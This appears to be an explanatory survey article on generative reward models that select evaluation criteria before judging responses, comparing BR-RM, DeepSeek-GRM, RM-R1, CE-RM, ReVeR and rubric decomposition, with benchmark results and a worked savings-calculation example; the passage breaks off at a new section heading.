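# Generative reward models that choose their criteria and re-evaluate responses in a second pass

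## How a reward model judges a response

A generative reward model is a language model that judges another model's response by writing an assessment before it gives a verdict. Developers use these judges, and the simpler reward models that came before them, to train language models and to pick the best of several answers to the same question. Most generative reward models decide what matters in the task, look for faults and choose a winner in one stretch of text. More recently, some researchers have built judges that first choose what to evaluate and note possible problems, then reread the responses using those notes. The clearest example is the branch-and-rethink reward model (BR-RM), which Jiao, Zeng and colleagues at the chip company NVIDIA introduced in *Think Twice* (2025).

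### What a reward model is for

Pretraining teaches a language model to continue text, but a good continuation is often a poor answer. To improve the answers, developers need a signal of which ones are better, and nobody knows how to define "better" with a formula. Developers usually collect comparisons instead and train a second model to predict them. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) describes the method behind the early chat assistants. Developers copy the language model and train the copy to predict which of two texts people would prefer. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the original model so that the copy scores its outputs higher. The copy is called the reward model, the original is called the policy, and the procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

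A reward model is also useful outside training. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) lists filtering training data as another use. A reward model's mistakes probably do the most harm in reinforcement learning, because training changes the policy in whatever way raises its score. If the reward model overrates long answers, the policy's answers get longer, as happened in several earlier studies cited in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026).

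A preference pair, the basic unit of data, consists of a prompt, two responses and a label marking the better one. The better response is called "chosen" and the other "rejected". Labels can come from human annotators, an automatic check such as a known answer, or another language model. Most results for reward models are reported as preference accuracy, the share of pairs in which the judge picks the response labelled better. Human labels are noisy, and Lambert and colleagues noted in 2024 that accuracy on the older human-labelled test sets topped out at 60 to 70% because the annotators disagreed with one another.

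### From scores to preferences

The scalar reward model, the older and simpler design, outputs one number per response and no text. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes the usual construction, which replaces the layer of a pretrained language model that predicts the next word with a linear layer that turns the model's last internal state into a score. Scoring a response takes one forward pass through the network.

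The training data contain winners and losers but no scores. A 1952 model of paired comparisons by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry connects the two. Write $r(x, y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The probability that $y_1$ beats $y_2$ is then

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the network so that the observed labels become as probable as possible, which means minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x,y_{\text{rejected}}))$ over all the pairs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that this is ordinary logistic regression on score differences. Using it does not commit anyone to the view that human values are really single numbers.

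*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports the scores that an 8-billion-parameter reward model gave to three answers to a prompt about Schrödinger's cat. The correct answer, which described the thought experiment as an illustration of quantum superposition, scored 4.48. A copy made wrong by changing "superposition" to "entanglement" scored 4.47, and a longer version of the wrong answer scored 4.66. If these are read as Bradley-Terry scores, the correct answer beats the shorter wrong one with probability $\sigma(0.01) \approx 0.502$, which is barely better than chance. The longer wrong answer beats the correct one with probability $\sigma(0.18) \approx 0.545$. For comparison, a lead of 2 points would give a probability of about 0.88.

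The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to every score changes no prediction, and a score of 4.48 means nothing by itself. Because the two responses in each training pair share a prompt, the loss also does nothing to make scores comparable across prompts. Each pair's gradient is weighted by one minus the predicted probability of the correct outcome. This weight is about 0.5 when the model cannot tell the responses apart and about 0.02 when the right one already leads by 4 points.

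A deeper limitation is that the loss function receives only the label of which response won, not whether the annotator preferred it because it was accurate, because it was polite or because its code ran. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) argues that scalar models therefore tend to pick up surface features that correlate with winning. Length is the standard example, since longer responses are over-represented among the chosen ones, as *Reward Bias Substitution* notes. But reward models can err in either direction on length. *One Bias After Another* (2026) compared scores for concise correct, verbose correct and incorrect answers to school maths problems. A model built on DeBERTa, an older and much smaller kind of network, rewarded verbosity, while some state-of-the-art models had overcorrected and penalised it.

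### Judges that write before they decide

A generative reward model keeps the language model's ability to write. Given the prompt and the responses, it generates an assessment and then a score or a preference. Because each word depends on the words before it, the assessment can influence the verdict. In 2024 the usual way to get such a judge was to prompt a general chat model, known as LLM-as-a-judge. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *RMB*, found that OpenAI's GPT-4o beat every scalar model they tested, though it scored only 0.738 to the best scalar model's 0.712. A human can inspect the text a generative judge writes, but writing it takes more computation. A scalar model runs once per response, whereas a generative judge's computation, as *CAMEL* (2026) notes, grows with the number of tokens (words or word fragments) it generates.

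A readable assessment may still be a poor one. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve language models with human annotators on 2,205 response pairs in seven languages. Asking the models for a written rationale before each verdict did not consistently increase their agreement with the humans. The models could also write rationales that fitted their verdicts even when those verdicts disagreed with the human ones. These were prompted general-purpose models, so the results may not apply to models trained specifically to reason about their judgments.

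*RM-R1* (2025) introduced the name "reasoning reward model" for generative reward models trained to reason at length before giving a verdict. One example is the Reward Reasoning Model (RRM), which Guo, Chi and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in *Reward Reasoning Models* (2025).

RRM reads a single prompt containing a query, two responses labelled Assistant 1 and Assistant 2, and a list of rules. Under these rules, if the query is harmless, RRM should first consider how precisely each response carries out the instruction, then its helpfulness, accuracy, level of detail, harmlessness and so on. If the query is harmful, safety comes first. RRM should also disregard the order of the responses, not favour length for its own sake, and never declare a tie. It then writes out its reasoning, in no prescribed order and at whatever length it needs up to a limit, and ends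 with the winner's name in a box. The reasoning and verdict together make up RRM's trace.

Guo and colleagues trained RRM on about 420,000 preference pairs, starting from small models that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model. They supplied no examples of good judging. The model generated its own reasoning traces, and each trace earned +1 if it ended by choosing the response labelled better and −1 if it did not. This is called an outcome reward because it depends only on the final verdict, not on the reasoning that led to it. They used the training algorithm GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which samples several traces for the same prompt and reinforces the ones that score above the group's average.

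To test whether the reasoning helped, Guo and colleagues trained a control called DirectJudge on the same data and base models, but had it give its verdict immediately. At 32 billion parameters, RRM scored 91.2% on the RewardBench test set and DirectJudge scored 90.4%. With reasoning, accuracy rose from 90.9% to 98.3% on maths and code problems but fell from 85.1% to 81.1% on the harder chat questions. Reasoning evidently helps when a judge can work out the answer and check the responses against it, but this comparison offers much less support for it on other tasks.

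A judge like RRM can revise its assessment partway through its reasoning. Guo and colleagues searched RRM's traces for words such as "wait" that signal a return to an earlier step, and found them in 63% of the 32-billion-parameter model's traces, compared with 53% for a model of the same size without the judge training. This is still single-pass judging, because the model chooses its criteria, finds faults and decides in one uninterrupted generation, and nothing requires it to state its criteria before it checks the response.

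### One response at a time, or two together

RRM is a pairwise judge, which compares two responses. A pointwise judge scores each response alone, as scalar reward models do. Generative judges can work either way, and in *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds from the same preference pairs. Their pairwise judge reads the prompt and both responses, then names the better one. Their pointwise judge reads the prompt and one response, reasons about it and gives a score from 0 to 10. During training, they had the pointwise judge score the two responses in each pair separately and rewarded it when the response labelled better got the higher score.

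Pairwise judging requires more comparisons as the number of candidates grows. To find the best of 32 responses, RRM can run a knockout tournament, which takes 31 comparisons. A full round robin takes 496, and Guo and colleagues convert its results into chess-style Elo ratings. On maths problems, they found the ratings 0.3 percentage points more accurate than the tournament for both model sizes they tried.

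A more serious weakness of pairwise judging is position bias, a tendency to favour a response because of where it appears in the prompt. A pointwise judge cannot have this bias because it is given only one response. The remedy for a pairwise judge is to run it twice, swapping the responses the second time. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) proves why one order is not enough. In its model, the log-odds that the judge prefers response A equal a quality term plus a position term when A comes first, and the quality term minus the position term when A comes second, so one order cannot separate the two terms. Averaging the log-odds from both orders gives the quality term, and half their difference gives the position term.

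Suppose a judge prefers response A with a probability of 80% when A comes first and 40% when it comes second. The log-odds are 1.39 and −0.41. Their average, 0.49, represents the effect of quality and corresponds to a 62% preference for A. Half their difference, 0.90, represents the effect of position, which is almost twice as large. Someone who tested only the first order would see an 80% preference for A instead of 62%.

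The judges that Mikhailov and colleagues tested, from very small models to GPT-5, tended to favour the first response, more strongly for some criteria and languages than for others. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four judges picked the right response in 60 to 69% of the pairs where swapping the order made no difference. Where swapping changed the preferred response, they were right in 47 to 51% of pairs, which is about chance. This fits the observation in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, that position bias is strongest when the two responses are close in quality. A flipped verdict probably means that the judge could not tell which response was better and chose by position.

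Style bias is a preference for length, formatting or tone over content, and it affects both pointwise and pairwise judges. It is harder to measure because people care about style too, so a fair test compares judges with human readers. In Mikhailov and colleagues' test, ten of the twelve judges favoured longer responses more often than the annotators did. *BiasReducer* (2026) tests reward models on seven features that can mislead a judge, including appeals to authority, an assertive tone and sycophancy.

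### The shared test sets

Researchers compare reward models on a handful of public benchmarks, most of which date from 2024 and reflect the models of that time.

RewardBench, from Lambert and colleagues, has 2,985 preference pairs in four categories: chat, harder chat, safety, and reasoning (maths and code). Random guessing scores 50%. Jiao and colleagues list one scalar model at 95.1%, so the benchmark no longer separates strong judges well.

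RewardBench 2 (Malik et al., 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench, with 1,865 prompts in six domains, most of them new questions from real users. The judge has to find the one correct response among four, which lowers the score for guessing to 25%. One domain instead tests whether the judge stays neutral between equally good answers, such as "red" and "green" when the prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow. Models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original.

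RM-Bench, from Liu and colleagues, tests whether reward models can separate substance from style. It has 1,327 prompts in chat, safety, maths and code, each with a correct and an incorrect response. Each response comes in three versions: concise, detailed, and detailed with headings and other formatting, which gives nine comparisons per prompt. "Hard" accuracy covers the three comparisons in which the incorrect response has the more elaborate style. On these, even leading reward models of 2024 averaged 46.6%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

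The RMB benchmark (Zhou et al.) has more than 18,000 response pairs covering 49 kinds of real-world request, 37 for helpfulness and 12 for harmlessness. It also has a best-of-N test, which a judge passes only by ranking the winning response above every losing one. The labels come from GPT-4's scores, which agreed with human annotators on 75 to 78% of a sample, so a high RMB score partly measures agreement with GPT-4.

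*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) was designed to test judges on questions too hard for crowdsourced annotators. It has only 350 pairs of responses, covering general knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding. GPT-4o wrote both responses in each pair, one objectively correct and one subtly wrong, so stylistic differences between models offer few clues to which is correct. Every judge sees each pair in both orders, and its verdict counts as wrong if it changes with the order. A judge that guesses independently each time, with no option of a tie, therefore scores about 25%, so a score below 50% can still be better than chance.

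### The complaint against a single pass

Jiao and colleagues call the common fault of existing reward models "judgment diffusion". They argue that a judge that must consider every criterion at once (each criterion being one quality of a response, such as factual accuracy) spreads its analysis too thinly to catch a small error that ought to decide the case, and style can decide it instead. They make this criticism of scalar models, which compress everything into one number, and of generative and reasoning reward models, whose long traces can still cover a fixed list of criteria superficially. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) make the related objection that scalar scores and overall verdicts often collapse many qualities into one coarse signal. They prefer rubrics, which are written sets of criteria that a judge can check one by one. BR-RM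 takes a narrower approach and makes the judge pick a few criteria for the case at hand before it decides anything.

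## How the judge chooses its criteria

The criteria a judge chooses can determine its verdict before it checks any claims. If it gives tone the most weight in an answer about drug doses, it may miss a wrong dose even on a careful second reading. Researchers have tried at least five ways of choosing criteria. These differ in whether the judge can write any criteria or is limited to a list, and in whether it sees the responses or only the task before choosing.

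### A fixed menu

BR-RM makes its choice in the first of its two turns and leaves the rereading to turn 2. Jiao and colleagues describe turn 1 with a formula that simplifies to

$$(K, a_1, a_2) \sim J(x, y_1, y_2)$$

where $J$ is the judge, $x$ is the prompt, and $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two responses. The judge generates three things in one go: $K$, a few criteria from a predefined set, and $a_1$ and $a_2$, its preliminary analyses of the two responses. The terms in brackets on the right are the judge's input. They include both responses, so the judge has already seen what it is judging when it makes its selection.

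The prompt for turn 1 tells the judge to compare the two responses and select the "cognitive abilities" that matter most for the query. The output has three labelled blocks. In the first, the judge names one to three abilities from this list: Information Accuracy, Computational Precision, Logical Reasoning, Implementation Capability, Safety Awareness, Response Completeness, Instruction Adherence and Communication Clarity. In the other two, it lists the critical issues in each response, looking only at the abilities it chose, or writes "None identified". A short guide explains what counts as an issue. Under Computational Precision, for example, it lists calculation errors, mistaken formulas and invalid steps. The guide marks wrong conclusions, code that does not work and harmful content as critical.

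The paper's text mentions nine candidate criteria, but the printed prompt lists eight, and the guide has no entry for Communication Clarity. Jiao and colleagues also give creativity as an example of a criterion in the set, but the prompt does not include it. This omission could matter when the judge compares two poems, because it can choose completeness, clarity or adherence to instructions, but not originality. Creativity appears only in the instructions for turn 2, which rank it third for open-ended tasks, after the user's intent and the quality of the content.

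The judge can choose one to three criteria from a list of eight, which allows 92 different selections. On RM-Bench, it picked 2.5 criteria on average, so it must have picked three at least about half the time. It chose Safety Awareness in 91% of the safety cases and Implementation Capability in 94% of the code cases. Jiao and colleagues take this as evidence that the menu works as a flexible set of categories and not as a rigid checklist. The judge certainly recognises what kind of task it has been given, but a simple rule that returned "Implementation Capability" for every coding question would do the same. The second or third criterion is harder to choose because it has to suit the particular pair of responses, and averages over a whole domain give little information about that choice.

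The menu of criteria seems to concentrate the judge's writing. Jiao and colleagues ran BR-RM and the single-pass judge RRM on samples of 100 cases from RM-Bench and had GPT-4o assign each sentence of their output to one criterion. On code, about 25% of RRM's tokens were about Implementation Capability, while more than 75% of BR-RM's were about either Implementation Capability or Computational Precision. The gap is probably smaller than these figures suggest, because the first covers one criterion and the second covers two. GPT-4o also used BR-RM's own categories, which are named in BR-RM's prompt but not in RRM's.

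A list of criteria doesn't help the judge when none of them separates the responses. In one case from RM-Bench, a user wanted a C++ function that takes a list of numbers and returns those with no even digits, in sorted order. The judge chose three sensible criteria, Implementation Capability, Computational Precision and Instruction Adherence, but found no critical issue in either response, so Turn 2 started with no suspected faults to check.

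### Criteria written on the spot

The obvious alternative to a menu is to let the judge write criteria for the case at hand. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, built DeepSeek-GRM this way at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. They call the criteria "principles" and describe the process in two steps:

$$P \sim J(x, Y), \qquad C \sim J(x, Y, P)$$

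The judge $J$ reads the query $x$ and the set of responses $Y$ and writes a list of principles $P$. The same model then writes a critique $C$ under those principles, which includes a score from 1 to 10 for each response. Liu and colleagues call the judge pointwise because it gives each response its own score, although it reads multiple responses together. Sampling the judge repeatedly produces different principles, and DeepSeek-GRM can add up the resulting scores.

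Before training the model, Liu and colleagues tested whether principles help by comparing judges with no principles, judges that wrote their own, and judges that received a filtered set. To make the filtered set, they had GPT-4o write principles and scores four times for each example and kept the principles whose scores agreed with the correct label. They tested the judges on the harder chat questions from RewardBench and on IFEval, a set of instruction-following problems.

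| Judge | Principles | Harder chat (%) | IFEval (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | None | 76.1 | 56.0 |
| GPT-4o | Its own | 75.9 | 55.6 |
| GPT-4o | Filtered | 77.8 | 57.5 |
| Gemma-2-27B | None | 59.1 | 56.1 |
| Gemma-2-27B | Its own | 64.0 | 55.8 |
| Gemma-2-27B | Filtered | 68.0 | 57.3 |

GPT-4o gained nothing from its own principles. Gemma, a smaller model from Google, gained 4.9 points on chat and nothing on IFEval. The filtered principles helped both models, but filtering requires the correct answer, which a judge in use does not have. Gemma's filtered principles also came from a stronger model. The filtered rows show how much room there was for improvement from better principles, which was less than two points for GPT-4o. Liu and colleagues concluded that the judge needed training to write good principles, and they trained it with reinforcement learning.

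The judge in *RM-R1*, also called RM-R1, reads the question and both responses, then classifies the task as "Chat" or "Reasoning" before choosing any criteria. Reasoning covers maths, coding and anything that needs domain knowledge or several steps of inference. Chat covers open-ended or factual conversation, changes of style, safety questions and general requests for help.

For a chat task, the judge writes a rubric for the question, weights each item, explains its choice of items and weights, and then compares the responses against the rubric. For a reasoning task, it solves the problem itself and uses its solution to check the responses for correctness, completeness and quality of reasoning. The whole procedure is called "chain of rubrics", although only the chat branch produces a rubric. The judge treats the two kinds of task differently because a criterion such as "be polite" is worth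 writing down for a conversation, while correctness nearly always comes first in a maths problem.

The judge's criteria depend on how it classifies the question. A medical question could fit either branch because it is factual conversation that also needs domain knowledge. If the judge sends it to the reasoning branch, it writes no criteria for safety or bedside manner. In that branch, a judge whose own solution is wrong can also mark down a correct response for disagreeing with it.

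### An open plan

In EvalPlanner (Saha et al., 2025), the judge writes a step-by-step plan for the evaluation instead of a list of criteria, and then carries it out. Unlike a list of qualities, a plan can include instructions such as "work out the answer, then compare the final lines" and set the order in which to follow them. Jiao and colleagues consider EvalPlanner the method most similar to their own, BR-RM. They say the main difference is that EvalPlanner's plan is entirely open-ended, whereas BR-RM has to choose from specific criteria.

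A free-form plan is hard to check because it has no fixed categories to count, whereas an observer can count how often BR-RM picks Safety Awareness. A judge can also write a plausible plan that leaves out the step that mattered.

The 70-billion-parameter version of EvalPlanner scored higher than the 14-billion-parameter BR-RM on RewardBench (93.8% against 92.1%) but lower on RM-Bench (82.1% against 85.9%). On RM-Bench, EvalPlanner did better when the wrong response had the more elaborate style (84.3%) than when the correct one did (81.1%), which is the reverse of the pattern for most judges. EvalPlanner and BR-RM differ in base model, size and training data, so their scores are not evidence of whether a plan or a menu is better.

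### Criteria from the task alone

The judges described so far can all read the responses while choosing their criteria. Two designs from 2026 withhold the responses during that step.

Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *CE-RM*, were concerned about consistency. Suppose that a pointwise judge writes fresh criteria for every response. It may mark one answer on accuracy and depth and another on accuracy and brevity, and the two scores then measure different things. Their judge, CE-RM-4B, writes one list from the query and applies it to every response:

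$$c \sim J(x), \qquad e_i \sim J(x, y_i, c)$$

Here $J$ is again the judge, $c$ is the list of criteria and $e_i$ is the evaluation of response $y_i$. The prompt for the first stage requires a minimal list, with the most important criteria first, no overlaps and no essential quality left out. In the second stage, the judge scores the response from 0 to 5 on each criterion and then gives an overall score from 0 to 10. If the response has a strength or weakness that the list does not cover, the judge may add an item called "Other Point(s)" and adjust the score.

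To test the idea, Hu and colleagues prompted Alibaba's Qwen3-Max to judge responses in three ways. With no explicit criteria, it scored 90.0% on RewardBench, 76.7% on RewardBench 2 and 79.8% on RM-Bench. With criteria written separately for each response, it scored 90.3%, 78.8% and 81.5%. With one shared list written from the query alone, it scored 90.6%, 79.8% and 83.0%. The shared list beat separate lists by 0.3, 1.0 and 1.5 points, and Hu and colleagues point out that this gap grew with the number of responses per query, which is two, four and six on these benchmarks.

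The consistency argument predicts that pattern, although the benchmarks differ in many other ways. The experiment is less relevant to BR-RM and DeepSeek-GRM, because those judges read the competing responses together and apply the same criteria to all of them, so they don't have the inconsistency that the shared list removes.

Hu and colleagues then trained their 4-billion-parameter model to write better lists. For each training query, the model writes four lists of criteria. Under each list, it evaluates the preferred response twice and the rejected response twice. A list's reward is the share of the four possible comparisons in which the preferred response scores higher:

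$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{criteria}} = \frac{1}{n_e^2} \sum_{j,k} \mathbb{1}\big(s^{c}_{j} > s^{r}_{k}\big)$$

where $n_e = 2$ is the number of evaluations per response, and $s^c_j$ and $s^r_k$ are the scores of the chosen and rejected responses. If the chosen response gets 8 and 6.5 and the rejected one gets 7 and 6, the chosen response wins three comparisons out of four and the list earns 0.75. This reward makes a vague list costly, since vague criteria let the scores wander from one evaluation to the next.

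Reinforcement learning modestly improved the judge's lists of criteria. The finished judge averaged 81.1% on the three benchmarks with its own lists and 80.0% with lists from a version that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. Trying more lists during training seems to have helped more than evaluating each list more often. Training with four lists and two evaluations of each gave an average of 77.4% over five benchmarks, while three lists with three evaluations of each gave 75.3% for about the same amount of computation.

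The second design is ReVeR. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, object to deriving criteria from responses because the criteria then depend on which candidates happen to be available. Comparing candidates does not reveal a requirement that all of them meet or all of them miss. In one of their examples, a user asked for a college recommendation, and both responses asked about the user's preferences without naming a college. ReVeR's rubric required a specific named college, so both responses failed that item. The item could not separate those two responses, but it would reward a third one that answered the question, which a reward model used for training has to do.

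ReVeR uses one model, the generator, to write the rubric and another to judge. The generator receives only the instruction. Before writing the criteria, it reasons about what the user wants delivered, how binding each stated requirement is, what a sensible reader would expect without being told, and how a response could look relevant but still fail. Its prompt requires each criterion to follow from the instruction or the type of task, allow for quite different good responses, remain useful for unseen responses, capture a real success or failure, and add something the other criteria do not cover.

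Every criterion that passes is either a hard rule or a principle. A hard rule is an explicit requirement that a response either meets or fails, such as a word limit. A principle is a quality that comes in degrees, such as how well a response explains its reasoning. The generator has to follow the user's wording. In one of the prompt's examples, the user asks for several things and adds that the response could "maybe" dispel some common myths. None of the rubric's seven criteria mentions the myths, because a response should not be penalized for leaving them out. In another example, the user asks for a reply containing only the word READY, and the rubric has a single criterion.

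The judge gives each hard rule 0 or 1 and each principle a score from 0 to 100. If a response meets $h$ hard rules and its principle scores average $\bar{p}$, its total is

$$S = h + \frac{\bar{p}}{101}$$

Since $\bar{p}$ is at most 100, the second term never reaches 1, so a response that meets three hard rules always beats one that meets two. Principles only decide between responses that meet the same number of hard rules.

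Liu and Wang also kept the responses out of the generator's training data. A larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, wrote each example rubric from the instruction alone, then scored the two responses separately under that rubric. They used the preference labels only to filter the examples, keeping those where the response labelled better scored higher, which happened for 30,310 of 41,388 pairs. The remaining rubrics had 4.9 criteria on average, and 56% of the criteria were hard rules.

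When Liu and Wang then trained the generator with reinforcement learning, its criteria became more generic. A rubric earned a reward only if it put the preferred response strictly ahead, so a tie earned nothing. Hard rules often produce ties, while graded principles rarely do. On a set of chat prompts, the share of hard rules fell from 48% to 38%. The share of criteria containing the word "accurately" rose from 1.9% to 7.2%, and the share containing "explicitly" fell from 4.8% to 1.6%. Hiding the responses from the generator did not prevent this shift, because the reward caused it.

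### Splitting broad criteria

A criterion such as "the explanation is clear" is true of most competent answers, so it rarely helps a judge choose between them. Recursive Rubric Decomposition (RRD) keeps splitting such criteria until they separate one response from another. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) compare this process to a doctor's diagnosis. A positive test for inflammation can indicate an autoimmune disease, an infection or a cancer, so the doctor orders narrower tests to tell them apart.

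RRD begins with eight sample responses to the prompt, four from GPT-4o and four from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. A language model reads the prompt and the samples and proposes a first set of yes-or-no criteria. If more than two of the eight samples satisfy a criterion, the model splits it into narrower ones. One filter then discards any criterion that favours the output of a weak model, Llama3-8B, over that of GPT-4o, on the assumption that such a criterion rewards worse responses. A second filter discards criteria that largely repeat existing ones. The cycle of splitting and filtering stops after 15 rejections. On JudgeBench, the rubrics grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20.

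Shen and colleagues explain with a formula why the filter for repetition matters. Suppose that there are $m$ equally useful criteria. Each one gives a signal of strength $\mu$ in favour of the better response, plus noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the noise in any two criteria has correlation $\rho$. If the judge adds up their verdicts with equal weights, its probability of error is at most

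$$\exp\left(-\frac{m\mu^2}{2\sigma^2\,[1+(m-1)\rho]}\right)$$

When the signal is as strong as the noise ($\mu = \sigma$) and the criteria err independently, going from 7 to 20 criteria lowers the bound from 3% to less than 0.01%. If their errors instead have a correlation of 0.3, the same increase lowers it only from 29% to 22%, and adding more criteria can't bring it below 19%. Adding criteria that overlap, such as many that all check whether an answer is well organised, therefore helps little.

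The filters leave some criteria correlated, so RRD also estimates from unlabelled data how strongly the criteria are correlated and gives less weight to those that overlap. Two criteria that almost always agree get a combined weight of about 1.4, compared with 2 for two independent criteria. On JudgeBench, with GPT-4o as the judge, this weighting scored 73.3%, compared with 70.0% for equal weights and 72.4% for weights that a language model assigned. The difference between RRD's weights and the model-assigned weights amounts to about three of the benchmark's 350 pairs.

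RRD can also split criteria too finely, so that they may describe quirks of the eight samples instead of qualities people care about. With equal weights, raising the limit from 15 rejections to 20 reduced accuracy from 70.0% to 66.3%. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the filter based on the weak model can also fail, because people sometimes prefer caution, brevity or refusal that a stronger model does not provide. They recommend switching the filter off for tasks where they do.

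### One prompt under three designs

A real user's prompt shows how much the designs can differ. The user asked, "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings," without giving an interest rate. Liu and Wang report two responses. Response A asks for the rate, how often interest is compounded and whether the user will add more money. Response B assumes a rate of 3% and arrives at \$336,960.71, which is wrong because $120{,}000 \times 1.03^{30}$ is \$291,271.50. Experts preferred Response A.

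The ReVeR criteria in the table are real output, slightly shortened. The other two rows are hypothetical examples of what those designs could produce.

| Design | Judge has read | Criteria |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Menu, as in BR-RM (illustration) | Prompt and both responses | Computational Precision; Response Completeness |
| Free principles, as in DeepSeek-GRM (illustration) | Prompt and both responses | Notices that the rate is missing; gets the compound interest right; presents any figure as an estimate |
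| ReVeR (actual) | Prompt only | Hard rules: asks for missing figures or states its assumptions; calculates correctly under them. Principles: explains its assumptions and the uncertainty; shows the method behind any figure |

A judge using this menu would check the arithmetic, where Response B went wrong. But none of the eight criteria covers whether a response notices that the question cannot be answered as it stands. The closest is probably Response Completeness, and a judge could easily use it to mark down Response A, which gives no figure.

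A judge that writes its own principles can name the missing rate directly, but it can also go wrong more easily. Given Response B's worked calculation, it might instead write "gives the user a concrete answer", which would favour the wrong response. RM-R1 would first have to choose a branch, and neither choice is straightforward here. The question involves maths, so its instructions point to the reasoning branch, but that branch requires it to solve the problem, and this problem has no single solution.

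ReVeR's generator predicted, without seeing Response B, that a response might assume a rate and then miscalculate. The judge gave Response A 2.99 and Response B 1.54. The result is more reassuring than the reason for it, because the experts' criteria all concerned how a response handled the missing information, not arithmetic. Under ReVeR's first hard rule, stating an assumption counts as much as asking for the missing information, so the wrong sum put Response B more than a point behind.

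Response A's 2.99 also implies an average of about 100 out of 100 on the two principles, even though both apply only to a response that makes assumptions or gives a figure, and Response A did neither. When a criterion has the form "if the response does this, it should do it well", a response can score well by not attempting it.

Criteria written from the prompt alone can also be wrong. Rubric-ARM, an earlier judge trained on contrasts between good and bad responses, generates its rubrics from the prompt. For this prompt, its rubric required the response to multiply "the given annual amount" by the number of years, although the user never mentioned an annual amount. Rubric-ARM chose Response B in all three repeats, with the responses in both orders.

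### Reading the responses first

A judge that has read the responses can choose criteria that target the differences between them. A rubric written in advance for a history question would probably not include a particular treaty date, but a judge can add that criterion when two responses give different dates. However, the judge may already favor one response and choose criteria on which that response wins. This can happen even if it writes the criteria before the verdict, because a language model can form a preference while reading the responses.

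Shen and colleagues report the strongest results in favour of reading responses before writing the rubric. On JudgeBench, GPT-4o scored 55.6% without a rubric, 42.9% with a rubric written from the prompt alone, and 66.8% with one written with sample responses in view. The benefit did not extend to a large set of human preferences from the website Chatbot Arena, where GPT-4o scored 64.7% with rubrics written with sample responses and 67.1% with no rubric. When Llama-3.1-405B was the judge, rubrics written with sample responses lowered scores slightly on both benchmarks.

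The samples were also separate from the pair being judged, so this experiment shows the value of seeing typical answers to a question but does not test criteria made to fit the two candidates. The quality of the samples mattered a great deal, since RRD's score fell from 73.3% to 62.3% when all the samples came from GPT-4o and none from Gemini 2.5 Pro. JudgeBench questions have right answers, so part of the gain may come from letting GPT-4o read a stronger model's solutions.

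Evidence that judges rationalise is mostly indirect. When DeepSeek-GRM kept getting a training example wrong, Liu and colleagues sometimes told it which response was better and had it try again. Some of the resulting critiques took shortcuts, especially on reasoning tasks. A judge that is given the answer has less need to work it out, and a strong initial preference for one response might have a similar effect.

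The first training stage of *RM-R1* comes close to teaching the judge to choose criteria that justify a verdict it has already reached. A stronger model received labels showing which response was better and explained why, and RM-R1 learned to imitate those explanations. In the chat examples, the explanations included rubrics written with the label available, but RM-R1 has to write its own rubrics without it.

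BR-RM's menu offers some protection, because a judge that favours the longer response cannot invent "thoroughness of examples" as a criterion. It can still choose Response Completeness over Information Accuracy, though. Jiao and colleagues did not test a version that picks from the menu before it sees the responses, which would have directly measured how much the responses sway the choice. ReVeR and CE-RM remove this influence from the criteria by hiding the responses, although CE-RM still allows a little of it through "Other Point(s)", which the judge writes after reading the response.

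Differences in method may explain why the drop to 42.9% seems to contradict the finding of Hu and colleagues that criteria written from the task alone work best. The two teams used different models and prompts. They also used the criteria differently, which may matter more. In the experiment by Shen and colleagues, the judge's verdict was a weighted sum of yes-or-no checks. On JudgeBench, both the correct response and the subtly wrong one can pass every generic check, and nothing outside the list can affect the sum. CE-RM gives graded scores, forms an overall judgment and can add a point that the list missed. After training, it scored 73.7% on JudgeBench with criteria it wrote before seeing any response. Criteria written in advance can therefore work on hard questions, at least when the judge does not have to treat them as complete.

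The choice also depends on how many responses a developer needs to compare. Criteria tailored to the pair are appealing when there are only two responses. With three or more responses to the same prompt, BR-RM selects criteria separately for each pair, so it could prefer A to B on accuracy, B to C on completeness and C to A on clarity, which leaves no winner. Judges that score each response separately against one list cannot produce such a cycle.

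## How well the chosen criteria match what matters

A judge that checks its criteria carefully can still pick the wrong response if those criteria leave out what made the other response better. To find out how often this happens, researchers need good criteria to compare with the judge's own. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had experts write criteria for 1,147 pairs of responses and measured how much those criteria helped.

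### Pairs chosen to mislead

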